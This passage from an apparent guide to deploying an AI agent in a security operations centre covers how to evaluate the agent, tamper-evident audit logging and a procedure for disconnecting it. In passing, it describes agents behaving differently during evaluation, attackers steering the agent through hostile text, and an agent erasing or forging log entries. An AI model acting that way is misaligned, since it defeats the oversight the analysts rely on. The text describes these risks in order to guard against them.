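| Expansion | Add one power or one department at a time | The previous addition has met the same measures for a month | Any earlier halt condition occurs, or reviewers approve over one in ten planted requests |

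Replaying past alerts is easier for an agent than live work unless the data excludes what the SOC learned later. A closed ticket contains the answer, and a threat feed may now list a domain that was unknown at the time of the attack. The engineer should give the agent only the records that existed when the alert arrived. The replay set also needs many false alarms, because without them an agent that calls every alert an attack would look accurate.

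In the parallel run, analysts should reach their own verdict before they see the agent's, unlike in the university study. The SOAR can meanwhile run each playbook without sending the final command. Roy and Singh (2026) propose this kind of dry run in *AgentSOC*, with an audit log and a way to undo each action, before the system gets full power to act. They tested the agent's reasoning on a small sample of login records, but not how the dry run affects safety.

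Four weeks of live alerts would show little about missed attacks. If 0.01% of alerts come from real attacks, as in the large SOC described at the start, 400 alerts a day would include only one such alert about every 25 days, so the company has to plant attacks. Even if all 60 planted attacks are caught, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence level, and this limit applies only to attacks like those planted.

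The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so planted attacks should look like ordinary alerts, and some should continue after launch. The agent goes back to the replay stage, and then through a short parallel run, whenever it gets a new model or prompt or a connector update changes what it reads or can do.

### Recording one action across several tools

If the agent isolates the accountant's laptop, each system involved records part of the explanation. An investigator can combine these records only if they all carry the same case number and trace ID and the systems' clocks are synchronized.

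| Time | Recorded by | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:05 | EDR | The alert, the rule behind it, the device ID and the script's command line |
| 09:00:20 | Token service | The agent's 30-minute permission to read, and who delegated the task |
| 09:01:10 | Each tool's connector | The exact query, the full reply and the connector's version |
| 09:03:40 | Agent's host | The model and prompt versions, the complete input and the proposed isolation |
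| 09:03:41 | SOAR | Each limit and rule it checked, the result and the command it sent |
| 09:03:43 | EDR | The command, its reference number and the account that sent it |
| 09:04:15 | SOAR | The laptop's confirmed state and the time the isolation will expire |

For an account closure, the SOAR should also save the approver's name and what the approver saw on screen. Kang and colleagues would also record the actions the agent considered, its confidence scores and any human override. The NSA wants logs to include failed authorisations and repeated or malformed requests, which may be the only trace of an attacker testing what the agent can do. MCP leaves all of this logging to the installer, so the company has to check that each connector produces these records.

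The agent must not be able to write to these logs, because an attacker who controls it through hostile text could then remove the evidence. Adding records would be as harmful as deleting them, since a false entry could show an approval that nobody gave. The agent's case notes are useful to analysts, but they are not an audit log because the agent can write to them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

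Each tool should send its records directly to a separate store that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones. Each record can include a cryptographic hash of the previous record, so that altering or removing an entry breaks the chain. Somebody should keep the latest hash elsewhere, because the chain alone would not show that the last few records were missing. Kang and colleagues suggest a one-way connection for high-impact systems, so that data can enter the store but no command can leave it.

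A compromised host can still send false records about itself, so a program should compare the host's records with the tools' records every few minutes. It should raise an alert if the EDR shows an isolation that the SOAR never sent or a search that the host never reported.

People are unlikely to find such mismatches by reading agents' logs. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on them because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The logs also preserve any hostile text the agent read, so an investigator who asks another model to summarise them exposes that model to it.

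### Disconnecting the agent

The company should decide in advance who may disconnect the agent, and let any on-call analyst do it without asking a manager. If an analyst disconnects it when there was no need, work is slower for some hours.

1. Set the SOAR to refuse every request from the agent. This stops new changes within seconds.
2. Stop the token service from issuing permissions, revoke existing tokens and disable the agent's accounts in all six tools. Cut its server off from the network too, because some tools may accept a token until it expires.
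3. Cancel whatever is waiting, including playbooks, approval requests, automatic retries and isolations that the EDR is holding for laptops that are switched off.
4. Save a copy of the server and its logs before anyone restarts or wipes it.
5. List every change made since the agent was last known to be working properly, using the records of the SOAR and the tools.
6. Decide on each change before reversing it, starting with those that stop essential work.
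7. Give the open cases to named analysts, and re-examine alerts that analysts closed on the agent's advice during that period.

Reversing every change at once would be quicker but dangerous. If an attacker triggered nine unnecessary isolations to distract analysts from a tenth laptop that was infected, releasing all ten would reconnect the infected one. Isolations also expire after four hours, even if the review is unfinished, so analysts must first extend any that might be justified. Some changes cannot be reversed, such as when an analyst has permanently deleted a message on the agent's advice.

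The first two steps work independently, which matters if the SOAR is down or an attacker controls it. Kang and colleagues call for at least two separate ways to halt an agent, and for measuring the probability that a qualified person can intervene in time. The company can estimate that probability with unannounced drills. If the on-call analyst stops the agent within ten minutes in 18 of 20 drills, including some at night, the estimate is 90%. The drills should include undoing real changes on spare laptops. If an undo fails or takes too long, Kang and colleagues would suspend the agent's power to make such changes until it passes a new test.

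Handing the work back to analysts may be the hardest step. At 15 minutes each, 400 alerts a day take 100 hours of work. If the agent cuts that to eight minutes each, they take about 53 hours, and a company that reduces its staff to match will be about 47 hours short, or nearly six full shifts, on the day it disconnects the agent. To cover that gap, the company needs a list of low-value detection rules to pause and an agreement with former analysts or an outside SOC for extra help.

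The remaining staff also must know how to investigate without the agent. Near the end of the university study, one analyst told Banstola and colleagues, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the agent). All the analysts who used it had worked in that SOC for at least six months and could return to the manual method. A recruit who has always had an agent may never have searched the SIEM alone. The company should run one shift a month with the agent switched off and time the tickets. This would also provide the measured manual baseline that the university study lacked.
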